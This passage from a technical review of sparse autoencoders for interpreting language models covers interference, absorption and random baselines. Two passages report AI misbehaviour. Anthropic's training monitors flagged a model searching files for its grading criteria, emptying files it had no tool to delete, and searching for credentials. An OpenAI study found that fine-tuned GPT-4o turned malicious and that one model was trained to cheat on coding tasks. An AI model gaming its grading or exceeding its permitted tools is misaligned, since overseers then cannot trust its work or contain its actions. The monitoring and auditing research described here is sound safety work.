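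A more basic difficulty is that squared error gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for one such direction, although changing activations along that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output. An SAE they trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used only two latents for it. Matryoshka SAEs change the objective differently, by requiring the first few atoms to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on. This protects general concepts from absorption, in which a narrower latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, but it lowers explained variance by about two percentage points on Gemma-2-2B.

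### Naming the latents afterwards

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the usual way to name a latent. A language model, the explainer, reads passages on which the latent fired strongly and writes a description. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict the latent's behavior on other passages.

Their example of how this goes wrong is a latent that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, in mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A random test set of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, and then any description that predicts that the latent won't fire on those tokens scores perfectly. Zhang and Wang also found that the latents that contribute most to the total activation are less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total activation in the median SAE and over 30% in some.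 An average over all latents gives the largest contributors no extra weight, although any explanation of the model's behavior is likely to involve them.

People also readily find patterns in random directions. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that scored highest along various directions in BERT, an older language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates, 82% for random directions, and 14% for random sets of sentences. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction, however the direction was chosen.

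Better labels make SAEs more useful. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for steering, which means adding a direction to activations to change the output. SAE latents scored 0.17 out of 2 on it, well below prompting at 0.89. Much of this failure came from not finding the right latent. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with supervised labelling and selection, the SAEs came close to a fine-tuning baseline, though they still scored below prompting.

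The latents an SAE learns also depend on the dictionary size, which someone has to choose. Wider SAEs tend to divide a broad latent into narrower ones, which may or may not correspond to finer distinctions in the model. Leask and colleagues reduced a small SAE's squared error by about 10% by adding latents from a larger one, so the small SAE had missed something. But when they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary, it explained 55% of their variance with about four components per atom, so many of the atoms look like combinations of these components. Makelov and colleagues showed that the training objective can produce splits by itself. They generated data from two clusters, and a dictionary of 1,000 random latents still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

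### Tracing an unexpected change in behavior

Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. trained the first SAEs on language models in 2023. A year later, Templeton et al. at Anthropic scaled the method to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for deception, sycophancy and insecure code. Forcing selected latents to activate changed the model's output in ways that matched their descriptions. These hand-picked successes showed that SAEs could run on a large model but gave little evidence of what SAEs were useful for.

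The best evidence on that comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated why fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it malicious in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, each covering a single domain such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

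Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training data. They then ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. To test the top 1,000 causally, they added each latent's atom to the original model's activations and measured how often the model gave malicious answers. They kept the ten latents that had the strongest effect without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same atoms from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less malicious.

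The strongest latent fires on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks with instructions to adopt a persona. Several others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic fan fiction. Someone writing a codebook for this problem would surely have included malice and insecure code, but would have been much less likely to include sarcastic fan fiction. Its presence suggests that training on bad advice strengthens a whole character, because bad advice is what certain fictional characters would give.

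The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the test prompts still showed no misalignment. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples in the health data and 75% in the code data. The latent separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, though that model scored 0% on the same misalignment test.

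Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy audit. They already knew about the misbehavior and had prompts that elicited it, and the fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the original model still fitted the new one. The audit did not depend entirely on knowing the misbehavior, since the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 when they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone. The causal test, however, did require that knowledge. They also report that they reached their findings faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but this is a judgment from experience, not a measured comparison.

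*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reuses the method but cancels out changes that come merely from training on a given domain. It takes the 200 latents with the largest increase in each domain and the 200 with the largest decrease, and people then choose among them by their descriptions. They gave priority to themes such as jailbreaks, toxicity and mockery, partly because earlier work had found them, so this selection is less likely to turn up a second unexpected result.

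### Removing a cue without labels for it

Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to repair a classifier, and Shi and colleagues describe the controls in detail. The classifier predicted a person's profession from Pythia-70M's activations. Gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. On balanced data, its accuracy was 24% for the group it classified least accurately. Marks and colleagues found 67 latents that influenced the classifier. A person read examples for each and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

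Accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24%, so the choice of latents mattered. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the group's accuracy to 89%, close to the 92% of a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. The larger Gemma-2-2B improved less before retraining (from 18% to 50%) but reached 93% afterwards.

No one had to label examples by gender, which is an advantage when the unwanted cue is hard to label. But the person reading the latents knew what kind of cue to look for, and Marks and colleagues did not compare the result with that of removing a gender direction learned from labels.

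### Monitoring models during training

Anthropic used SAEs on a much larger scale in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for a list of concepts, including deception, cheating on tasks and distress. It later added latents that stood out in individual investigations. During training, it regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

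In one flagged case, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. In another, a latent for guilt and shame was active as the model emptied files it had no tool to delete. Anthropic found that the tool was missing because of a bug, and noted that rewarding such workarounds might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

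These finds are useful, but they are selected examples, and a top 1% threshold flags something even in a perfectly behaved model. Much of the list was also fixed in advance, as with a codebook, and a labelled probe might have worked equally well for that part. The latents added later are better evidence for learning the dictionary.

Anthropic also tested the effects of some latents. When the model was searching for credentials, adding a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse. Subtracting the latent also reduced the searching, because the idea no longer came up and the model continued the task by ordinary means. The latent's description was reasonable, but nobody could have predicted both effects from it. Comparing activations before and after training, as Wang and colleagues did, worked less well here because the effects of individual latents often changed during training.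 A rise in activation therefore did not explain a change in behavior. This supports the warning that a brief fine-tuning run is an easy case.

### Where laboratories stand

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still describes SAEs as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behavior, but lists the volume of output and the number of uninteresting latents, such as those for syntax, as drawbacks. A 500-token answer with 100 active latents per token produces 50,000 readings. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests how well an AI agent can uncover hidden behaviors in other models, SAE latents needed two rounds of filtering by another language model before the agent received them.

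Der, Kamath and Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellows program, averaged the activations over each turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which would cut those 50,000 readings to 100. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-level latents as a description 77% of the time, but they were less accurate for identifying the right turn among ten candidates (74%, against 95% for ordinary latents).

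Anthropic has also developed a method that doesn't use separate latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents using this method beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark. The method doesn't need a list of concepts either, or a naming step, but Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details.

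Google DeepMind reduced its SAE work in 2025, when Kramár and others on its interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now chooses methods by their results on concrete problems, and cites a case in which simple steering worked better than more complex techniques. However, the team later released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and Smith and Nanda supervised a project that uses SAEs to analyse data.

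A more fundamental challenge comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that trained the SAEs used in *AuditBench*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable, so there is no need to train a second model to untangle them. He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but partly overstated, and quotes an observer who found interpretability researchers much less excited about it than outsiders.

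If Cammarata is right, the case for SAEs is weaker, but that doesn't support random codebooks, because neurons are also learned during training. His argument applies most directly to the neurons inside each layer. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so reading it would still require a set of directions, though the neurons' output weights might provide them.

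## Interference when many vectors are added together

The examples so far added two or three vectors. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use an average of 80 to 320 atoms per activation, and each extra vector in a sum adds interference.

### The noise in a random sum

Suppose y is the sum of k different vectors from a random codebook, each of length 1, in a space with d dimensions. To test whether a vector v is in the sum, take its dot product with y. If v is a member, the result is

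v · y = 1 + (the dot products of v with the other k − 1 members)

The 1 is v's product with itself. Each of the other products has mean 0 and variance 1/d, because random vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the variances of independent terms add. A member therefore scores 1 plus noise with standard deviation √((k − 1)/d), while an absent vector scores only noise, with standard deviation √(k/d).

A single absent vector rarely causes trouble. But the lookup compares y with all M entries of the codebook, and one high score among them is enough for a false match. The largest of M normally distributed values grows like √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so the largest false score is roughly √(2k ln M / d). If the lookup counts a vector as present when it scores above 1/2, it is reliable as long as

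k < d / (8 ln M)

The capacity is proportional to the number of dimensions and depends only weakly on the size of the codebook. Increasing the codebook from a thousand entries to a million only halves the capacity.

Published analyses agree with this rule. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) uses the same halfway threshold and proves that the chance of any false match is at most 2M exp(−d/8k), which becomes small once d is somewhat larger than 8k ln M. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) rounds each dot product to the nearest whole number, which amounts to the same threshold, and also finds that d must grow like k ln M. Counting the members that two sums of k vectors share requires d to grow like k² ln M.

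Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, study a slightly different task, in which every stored symbol has a known position and the reader picks the best match for each position. For an error rate of ε, they need

d/k = 4 [ln(M − 1) − ln(2ε)]

The factor is 4 instead of 8 because the correct codebook entry only has to score higher than the others, not exceed a fixed threshold. The theory closely matched simulations of several VSAs. For long sequences, accuracy does not depend on how the vectors' components are drawn.

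These guarantees all assume that someone chose the set without looking at the vectors. If one codebook has to work for every possible set of k members at once, Thomas and colleagues' guarantee requires d to grow with k². Better vectors would not avoid this growth, because Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues that any single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to read back every combination.

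### Twenty vectors and 160 vectors

The figures in this table are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from experiments. They are for a random codebook of 73,728 entries, the same size as Korznikov and colleagues' SAE dictionary, in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. For this M, √(2 ln M) is 4.7, which slightly overstates the maximum, so the table uses the more exact value of 4.3.

| Vectors in the sum | Noise (standard deviation) | Lowest score of a member | Highest score of an absent entry | Absent entries above 0.5 |
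|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.40 | almost never any |
| 80 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.81 | about 270 |
| 160 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.14 | about 2,100 |
| 320 | 0.37 | −0.08 | 1.61 | about 6,600 |

Lookup works with 20 vectors because every member scores about twice as high as the best false match. With 160, a common setting for SAEs, the best false match scores higher than a typical member. Taking the 160 highest scores instead of using a threshold would give about 114 members and 46 false matches. In Frady and colleagues' task, where the position of each symbol is known, the best match would be right about 30% of the time.

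Thomas and colleagues' bound is stricter because it is a guarantee. For the same codebook, it allows 17 vectors with at most a 1% chance of a false match, but only three if the codebook has to work for every possible set of vectors.

Real sums would be harder to read because features differ in strength. A feature with strength 0.3 added to 20 others of strength 1 would score below the best false match.

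A random codebook read by simple lookup could not replace an SAE of the same size with 160 active latents. The limit doesn't necessarily apply to the SAE itself, because its atoms aren't random and its trained encoder does more than look up dot products. The Hyperdimensional Probe avoids the problem by adding far fewer vectors. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,996 words, the rule allows sums of about 64 vectors, and an analogy needs only two bound pairs.

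### Subtracting what is already known

The simplest remedy is a better threshold, but it can't help much once the scores of members and absent entries overlap. In the example with 160 vectors, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 reduces the false matches from 2,100 to 46, but loses about 45 members. Knowing how many members to expect helps. In *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations*, Hersche, Opala and colleagues trained an image network to output a sum of bound vectors, one for each object in a picture. For grids of up to nine objects, a lookup with a threshold recognised 83.6% of the objects, compared with 95.3% when the number of objects was given.

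Matching pursuit removes interference by decoding one vector at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds the procedure into an SAE, describes the steps:

1. Start with a residual equal to the input.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Add that atom to the reconstruction, with the dot product as its weight, and subtract the same amount from the residual.
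4. Go back to step 2 until enough atoms are in use.

For example, take three atoms in two dimensions, A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.8, −0.6), and the input 3A + B = (3.6, 0.8). Simple lookup gives scores of 3.6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2.4 for C, so C scores almost as high as B though it is absent from the input. Matching pursuit picks A and subtracts 3.6A, which leaves (0, 0.8). Now B scores 0.64 and C scores −0.48, so C no longer looks like a match. The weights of 3.6 and 0.64 are still wrong, but fitting A and B together afterwards gives exactly 3 and 1.

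Subtracting a correctly identified vector from a sum of k random vectors leaves k − 1 terms that cause noise, but subtracting a wrong one leaves k + 1. VSA researchers often guess all the vectors first, then revise each guess after subtracting the others, which they call explaining away. If a fraction p of the guesses is right, about 2(1 − p)k terms remain, half of them vectors that the guesses missed and half wrong guesses that were subtracted. The subtraction therefore reduces the noise only if more than half of the guesses are right.

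Sparse regression keeps every weight open to revision. It holds the vectors fixed and searches for the weights that minimise the SAE's training loss. A typical algorithm starts with all weights at zero. In each round it computes the residual, changes each weight in proportion to its vector's dot product with the residual, and then moves every weight a little toward zero. An absent vector may gain weight in the first round because it overlaps with several members, but it loses this weight once the members account for the sum.

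### How the decoders compare

*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten decoders on sums of random vectors with 500 entries. Each sum stored a sequence of symbols, with each symbol's vector shuffled according to its position. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, the best earlier method recovered 0.60 bits per dimension, equivalent to reading about 45 symbols correctly. A combination of sparse regression and matching pursuit recovered 1.26 bits per dimension, equivalent to about 95 symbols. The halfway threshold would allow only about 14 symbols.

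Explaining away extended the range in which decoding was almost perfect, but its accuracy fell sharply once too many of the first guesses were wrong. Matching pursuit, which removed the most confident guess first, worked for longer sequences, and its accuracy declined more gradually. But for 100 symbols, it takes up to 5,050 lookups, compared with up to 100 for each round of explaining away. The most accurate decoders needed several orders of magnitude more computation than plain lookup.

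Their advantage also depends on having an exact sum. When Kleyko and colleagues limited the entries of the sum to a small range, explaining away did worse than lookup alone. The simplest decoders were best when only −1, 0 and +1 were allowed. The Hyperdimensional Probe's targets keep only the sign of each entry, so it would probably gain little from subtraction even if its encoder added no errors.

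Hersche and colleagues measured the damage from wrong subtractions on a harder problem, in which each vector in the sum is a product of two unknown vectors. There were 12,100 possible products and only 256 dimensions. They searched for each product with a resonator network, an iterative method for factoring bound vectors, and then subtracted it. With one step per product, this could reliably decode only a single product, so it couldn't decode sums. With twice as many steps and a final choice of the best candidates, it could decode five. Making four parallel attempts at every step and subtracting only the most promising result increased this to eight.

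A better decoder might be able to recover 160 vectors from their sum. Choosing 160 entries out of 73,728 takes about 1,640 bits, or 0.7 bits per dimension, which is well below the 1.26 that Kleyko and colleagues reached. But their largest alphabet had 100 symbols, and the amount recovered fell as the alphabet grew. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse regression in theory needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/k). That product is about 980 here, but the formula leaves out a constant factor, so we can't tell from it whether there are enough dimensions. Sparse regression would plausibly succeed on an exact sum with equal weights, but real activations are not exact sums, and their weights are not equal.

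### Learned dictionaries make systematic errors

In a random codebook, the overlap between two vectors is unrelated to their meanings. If "Paris" and "Tuesday" interfere, a new draw of the codebook will probably separate them. In a network or an SAE, training shapes the overlaps. The two features that shared one number in the earlier example have a cosine of −1, but they interfere only when both are present. Interference in a learned representation can therefore be lower on typical inputs than you would expect from the angles, and much higher on unusual ones.

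SAE training adds errors of its own. The best documented is absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction w_1 and the word "short" by an orthogonal direction w_2, so the activation for "short" is w_1 + w_2. An SAE with one atom for each direction needs two latents of strength 1 to reconstruct this activation, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2.

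Suppose the second atom points along w_1 + w_2 instead. One latent then rebuilds "short" exactly, with a penalty of 1.41 if atoms have length 1. The SAE still rebuilds every other S-word from the first atom, so reconstruction is still perfect. But the latent for "starts with S" no longer activates on "short". Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a continuous path between two such solutions when atom length is not restricted. Along this path, reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls steadily, so following it lowers the training loss.

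They found such a case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent identified words that start with S well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. Switching it off reduced the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6, while no other latent changed this difference by more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of that latent's atom along the "starts with S" direction. So the latent for "short" carried the information about the word's first letter.

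Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with the number of latents and with sparsity. These figures depend on hand-set thresholds and come only from a first-letter spelling task, so the rate for other concepts could be quite different. The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption on the same kind of task from 0.49 to 0.05.

An SAE with too few atoms makes the opposite mistake, called hedging, in which it merges features that tend to occur together. Suppose it has one atom for "dog" and "leash", and that a fifth of the activations with a dog also contain a leash. If the two directions are at right angles and have equal strength, the atom with the smallest squared error tilts 13° from "dog" toward "leash", which reduces the error by about 24% compared with pointing straight at "dog". The latent's value is then 0.97 for a dog alone, 1.20 for both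 and 0.23 for a leash without a dog. This calculation includes no sparsity penalty, so the tilt comes from reconstruction error alone.

Chanin and colleagues found that hedging becomes stronger as the dictionary gets smaller. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, so changing the size alone can't be expected to eliminate both. A merged latent is accurate if the network itself stores "dog" and "leash" along a shared direction, as small models sometimes do with correlated features.

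### What a one-pass encoder can correct

An SAE's encoder weights don't have to match its atoms, so the encoder can remove some interference in a single step. In the example with A, B and C, the encoder could use the weights (1, −0.75) for A, (0, 1.25) for B and (0, −1.67) for C. For 3A + B, these weights give 3, 1 and −1.33. ReLU turns the −1.33 into 0, so all three latents are exactly right. Matching pursuit needed two rounds and a refit to get the same result.

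When C occurs alone, the same encoder gives the latent for A a value of 1.25, though A is absent. No choice of weights avoids this, because B and C together span the whole plane, so weights that make the latent for A insensitive to B leave it sensitive to C, and vice versa. Matching pursuit handles this input correctly, since C scores highest and leaves no residual. A one-pass encoder's weights fix in advance which interference it cancels, and training will favour the combinations that are common in the data.

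O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover all the sparse combinations that a better method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that a more expressive encoder closes the gap only if training also finds the best weights for each activation.

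Their experiments on artificial data show a moderate effect. One setup had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the true atoms were given, the latents from an encoder with a hidden layer correlated nearly 10% more strongly with the true feature strengths than the standard encoder's did. Optimising the latents separately for each input did better still. When the methods also had to learn the atoms, sparse coding, which solves a regression for each input, beat the standard SAE by more than 10%. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

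The result on GPT-2 was less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on one layer and had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each. The descriptions predicted the latents' behavior with a median score of about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding with 100 steps per batch. The encoder with a hidden layer, which works in one pass like the standard SAE, scored 0.83. They attributed sparse coding's weak result to poor tuning. Even so, the improvement on real activations came from a more powerful encoder rather than from iteration.

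Some researchers also argue for keeping the encoder weak. The language model's own layers have to read features with fairly simple operations, so an elaborate solver might recover information that the model can't use. Shi and colleagues note that nobody had tested this argument when its proponents made it. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations are the product of many layers of computation, so limiting the encoder to a single linear step is unreasonably strict.

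Better inference can't correct wrong atoms. In the absorption example, the only exact way to write w_1 + w_2 with the two learned atoms sets the "starts with S" latent to zero, so matching pursuit and sparse regression would leave it inactive, just as the SAE's encoder does. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this kind of limit on artificial data by keeping an SAE's atoms fixed and replacing its encoder with sparse regression. The regression did better than the encoder, but the atoms were the main obstacle. Classical dictionary learning didn't solve the problem either. With 5,000 features, its atoms had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true directions.

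*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews the evidence on iterative encoders and concludes that their benefit depends on the task. It cites experiments on Pythia-160M in which fitting latents separately for each input made the latents more selective for chosen concepts and generally improved interventions on the model's output. Reconstruction, probing and intervention scores don't necessarily improve together.

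### Predicting errors and reducing them

Interference is much easier to predict in a random codebook than in an SAE dictionary. The designer can calculate the noise before drawing any vectors, and can check the calculation by drawing the codebook again. No comparable formula predicts which words an SAE latent will miss. Researchers already had first-letter labels when they found that the latent for S missed "short", but most concepts of interest have no such labels.

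Interference is also easier to reduce if the codebook has its own space. Reliable lookup of 160 vectors among 73,728 would take about 14,300 dimensions, six times as many as Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has. A designer can choose that number, but the encoder must then be larger. For random atoms in activation space, the model fixes the dimension d, so they depend entirely on the decoder. For a learned dictionary, changing the training objective can nearly eliminate a particular error, as Matryoshka training does on the task where researchers can measure that error.

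However, the noise formula covers only interference in the sum that the designer builds. The language model's activation also contains interference, which the Hyperdimensional Probe's encoder has to undo before the codebook is useful. If the encoder mistakes one feature for another because the model stores them in similar directions, its output will be close to the wrong codebook vector. Cleanup will then return the wrong word with a high score, no matter how many dimensions the codebook has.

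## Reconstruction and benchmark scores when directions are random

The overlaps that cause interference also help with reconstruction. A random atom is almost never exactly perpendicular to an activation, so a weighted sum of enough random atoms rebuilds part of it, even though the atoms are unrelated to the language model. A dictionary of meaningless directions therefore scores above zero, and a trained SAE's score means little without a random dictionary's score for comparison.

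### What geometry alone predicts

The predictions below are rough estimates from the geometry of random vectors, and Korznikov and colleagues do not report them. They assume SAEs the size of those for Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 atoms and 160 active latents.

Take any activation and scale it to length 1. Its cosine with the best of the 73,728 random atoms is about 0.09. Subtracting that atom's contribution removes 0.09², or about 0.8%, of the activation's squared length. If matching pursuit could do this 160 times with equal success, the share left over would be

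(1 − 0.008)^160 ≈ 0.28

So random atoms would explain about 72% of a vector that has no structure at all.

That figure is an upper bound because it assumes a fresh set of 73,728 atoms for every pick. With one fixed set, the best-matching atoms are picked first, and the other atoms' overlaps with the residual change only slowly. An average pick therefore removes closer to 0.5% than 0.8%, which lowers the estimate to between 55% and 60%.

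A standard SAE chooses all its atoms in one pass, which makes its reconstruction less accurate. The 160 atoms with the highest dot products have an average squared cosine of about 0.43%, and their squared cosines add up to S = 0.69. But these atoms all point partly in the direction of the same activation, so they partly overlap. If each atom's weight is proportional to its dot product, with the best overall scaling, the explained share is S / (1 + S), or about 41%.

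If the atoms point in uniformly random directions, none of this depends on what the activation contains. For a Frozen Decoder with such atoms, Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 0.43 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.40 at layer 19. For Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and SAEs with 131,072 atoms, the same formula gives 0.30, and they measured 0.27. Chance overlap and a one-pass choice of atoms are enough to explain these scores, without assuming that the SAE has found any structure in the activations.

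Covariance-matched atoms reach 0.57 at layer 12. They concentrate in the directions in which activations vary most, so they have less space to cover.

### The experiment on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. They compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of baseline, keeping the data order and settings the same:

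- The Frozen Decoder trains only the encoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each atom move, but pulls it back whenever its cosine with its starting direction falls below 0.8. Training adjusts the encoder without restriction.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random direction. Training adjusts the atoms and the thresholds above which latents fire.

Besides explained variance, they used three tests. One is sparse probing, which covers five kinds of concept, such as professions, languages and news topics. For each concept, it picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.50. A second version uses the best five latents.

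The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing the others. The SAE encodes the token "Paris", and a learned mask selects which latents to replace with their values from "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

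The automated interpretability test used GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge for 200 randomly chosen latents. Half of the 100 test passages for each latent activated it, so guessing would again score 0.50.

These are the averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
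|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform atoms | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Frozen Encoder, covariance-matched weights | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The interpretability scores come from a single run. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen one 0.88.

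### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing pairs of scores such as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These pairs come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes that close on both tests. The Frozen Decoder with covariance-matched atoms scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

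They also ran significance tests across the three sites and two SAE architectures, with 30 comparisons for each score. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The paper's text says that roughly a quarter of the differences in probing and editing were not significant, but by these counts it was 19 of 60, nearly a third.

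By a count from the paper's tables, the SAEs with a completely frozen encoder or decoder were significantly worse in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. One of the frozen runs on Llama-3-8B failed outright, with an explained variance of zero, which slightly raises these counts. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, the only baseline whose atoms can move, was significantly worse in two of six comparisons on probing and none of six on editing. The claim of a match therefore rests largely on this baseline. Even there, three seeds per SAE give a test little power, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

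An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the causal editing test, because it would make none of the intended changes and preserve everything else. At layer 12, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above this baseline, the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.23, and the Frozen Decoders about 0.06. Random atoms that stay fixed are therefore poor tools for editing. At layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so Shi and colleagues point out that layer 12 is the only informative site for this test.

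The completely random atoms do much better on probing. The covariance-matched version scores 0.19 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate this score, because among tens of thousands of latents a few will correlate with almost any concept. When probing with five latents, the difference grows from 0.03 to 0.05, which they attribute to learned latents combining better.

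Another problem with using a Frozen Decoder to check the probing and interpretability scores is that both depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines without using the atoms. An SAE with random atoms and a trained encoder can have latents that fire on sensible sets of inputs, and a good description of such a latent describes what the encoder learned. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two scores, and it does worse. It reaches 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7 for interpretability. That is still more than one might expect from random directions with a threshold, but it is below 0.90.

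In the language model experiments, every baseline has some trained part. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with completely untrained ones on CLIP, a vision model, but only by looking at the images that activated each latent. Trained latents showed clearer concepts at two of the four layers, but many trained latents were ambiguous at the other two.

These results are discouraging for using random atoms as a working dictionary. With the same number of active latents, the Frozen Decoder explains a third to a half less variance than the trained SAE, and someone still has to interpret each latent.

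### The lazy-training argument

In neural network theory, lazy training occurs when a large network fits its data while its weights hardly move from their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues designed the Soft-Frozen Decoder to test whether SAEs do something similar. They suspected that SAEs seem to discover features but are efficiently using nearly random directions.

Their first piece of evidence comes from training a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of the training steps, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most atoms still pointed close to their starting directions. At 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosines between atoms and their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. The atoms' directions are reported only for the first tenth of training, so these results don't show how far the atoms had moved by the end.

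The second piece is a probability calculation. An atom in the Soft-Frozen Decoder can reach a given feature's direction only if it starts within a cosine of 0.8 of it. For one random atom in n dimensions, the chance of this is at most

exp(−n × 0.8² / 2)

With n = 2,304, this is about 10⁻³²⁰, and multiplying by 73,728 atoms makes no practical difference. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the atoms cannot align with meaningful features better than chance, and therefore that the good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

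The calculation is correct, but it only rules out an atom that points *exactly* at a feature. An atom of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction r can be written as

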